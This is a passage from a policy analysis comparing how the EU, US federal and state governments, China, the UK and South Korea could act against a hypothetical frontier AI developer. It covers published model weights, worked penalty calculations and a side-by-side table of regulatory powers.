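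The EU would also have to consider how Washington might react. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, warned in Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) that the Trump administration could treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests, as he said it had when the EU enforced its digital markets rules. That risk gives the Commission a reason to prefer dialogue to enforcement, even where its legal powers are clear.

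### Published weights

Suppose the model has a trillion parameters and each takes up one byte. Someone with a connection of one gigabit per second, or 125 million bytes per second, could download the weights in a little over two hours:

10^12 ÷ (1.25 × 10^8) = 8,000 seconds

Even an order sent the same evening might arrive after people had copied the model. The Commission could require the developer to take down the files and could fine it, because the AI Act's exemption for open-source models does not cover those with systemic risk. But the Commission couldn't recall the copies, and anyone who removed their safeguards would use far too little compute to count as a provider under the Act.

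The Commerce Department would have to act before the weights were published, and could expect a First Amendment challenge. Export rules exclude published software. Harvard Law Review considers this exclusion a plausible defence even for Fable, and it would be a much stronger defence for released weights.

Governments could still act against people who use the copies. In China, a company that built a public chatbot on them would have to register it. According to Perkins Coie's *White House Issues Executive Order Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, the June order directs enforcement resources toward criminal misuse of AI. Prosecutors would first have to identify the offender, who might be abroad and running the model on private hardware.

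### What the penalties would cost

The maximum fine under the EU's AI Act would be:

3% × $60 billion = $1.8 billion

This assumes that turnover in the preceding financial year was also $60 billion. The developer takes in the amount of the fine in about 11 days. A fine under EU data protection law could be higher, up to 4% of turnover, or $2.4 billion, but a regulator would have to find that the developer itself had broken the rules on personal data.

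One Californian violation costs at most $1 million:

$1 million ÷ $60 billion ≈ 0.0017%

The developer takes in that amount in under nine minutes. New York's maximum is also $1 million for a first violation but rises to $3 million for each later one, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026). Suppose the developer fails to publish its risk summary, makes a misleading statement, misses a required report and breaks its own framework. If each counts as one violation, the maximums are:

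California: 4 × $1 million = $4 million

New York: $1 million + 3 × $3 million = $10 million

Together they total about 0.023% of turnover. Failing to file New York's disclosure statement would add $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a year. South Korea's maximum fine of 30 million won, roughly $20,000, is about 0.00003% of turnover, or around ten seconds of the developer's revenue.

American export law could produce a larger penalty than any of these. Commerce's letter to Anthropic threatened both civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The civil maximum can reach twice the value of the forbidden transaction. If the developer ignored a valid order and sold $900 million of access to foreigners, it could owe as much as the EU's maximum fine:

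2 × $900 million = $1.8 billion

This penalty is for disobeying the order. A developer that complied would owe nothing, however careless it had been with the model.

### The regimes side by side

The percentages are shares of the invented developer's turnover.

| Regime | What triggers it | Earliest power | Strongest power | Maximum penalty | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Notice within two weeks (disputed for models not meant for sale) | Restriction, withdrawal or recall (never used) | $1.8 billion (3%) | Requests for information |
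| US federal government | Officials' judgement of the risk | Voluntary review before release | Is-informed letter (legal basis disputed) | Twice the value of forbidden exports, plus criminal penalties | One publicly known letter to a model developer, Anthropic |
| California | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Summaries of internal-use risk | Lawsuit by the attorney general | $1 million per violation (0.0017%) | No known penalty under SB 53; OpenAI sued under older laws |
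| New York | Same as California | Disclosure statement before development in the state | Lawsuit by the attorney general (not yet available) | $1 million, then $3 million per violation (0.0017%, then 0.005%) | None before 1 January 2027 |
| China | A public AI service in China | Security assessment before launch | Refusing registration or blocking the service | 10 million yuan under the Cybersecurity Law (0.002%) | Hundreds of registrations; no known penalty over a dangerous capability |
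| United Kingdom | The developer's consent | Testing before release | None that can stop a model | None under an AI law | Tests since 2023 |
| South Korea | 10^26 operations and two further conditions | Data requests and inspections (unused during the grace period) | Order to stop a violation (no known use) | 30 million won (0.00003%) | Grace period until at least late January 2027 |
| International bodies | No automatic trigger | Warning through the planned US–China channel (no known use) | None | None | Joint tests and reports |

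### Where power and procedure don't match

Commerce's is-informed letter is the fastest power in the table, but its procedure is the least clear. The voluntary review that comes before it is also hard to examine. A watchdog suing for records calls the review a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could publish a control in 0Y521, a holding category in its export regulations, so that all developers would know which abilities concern the government. This would make orders more predictable, but it would not settle whether answering a foreigner's question counts as an export.

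California's and New York's laws set out who must report, to which office and by when, but they give officials no general power to switch off a model they learn is dangerous.

The EU comes closest to combining the two once a model is on sale, because the AI Office can demand information, test the model and have it withdrawn under published rules. Its position is weaker while a developer is using the model only internally, because the developer can dispute whether the AI Act applies.

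Of the four stages, published weights are the least covered by existing powers. Legislators could close most of the gaps in oversight of internal use by requiring access and reports, but no law can retrieve a file from everyone who has copied it, so any effective intervention has to come before publication. In this case, about four months pass between the intrusion and the release of the weights. That is long enough to test the model if an authority with the power to demand access hears about the intrusion in May.
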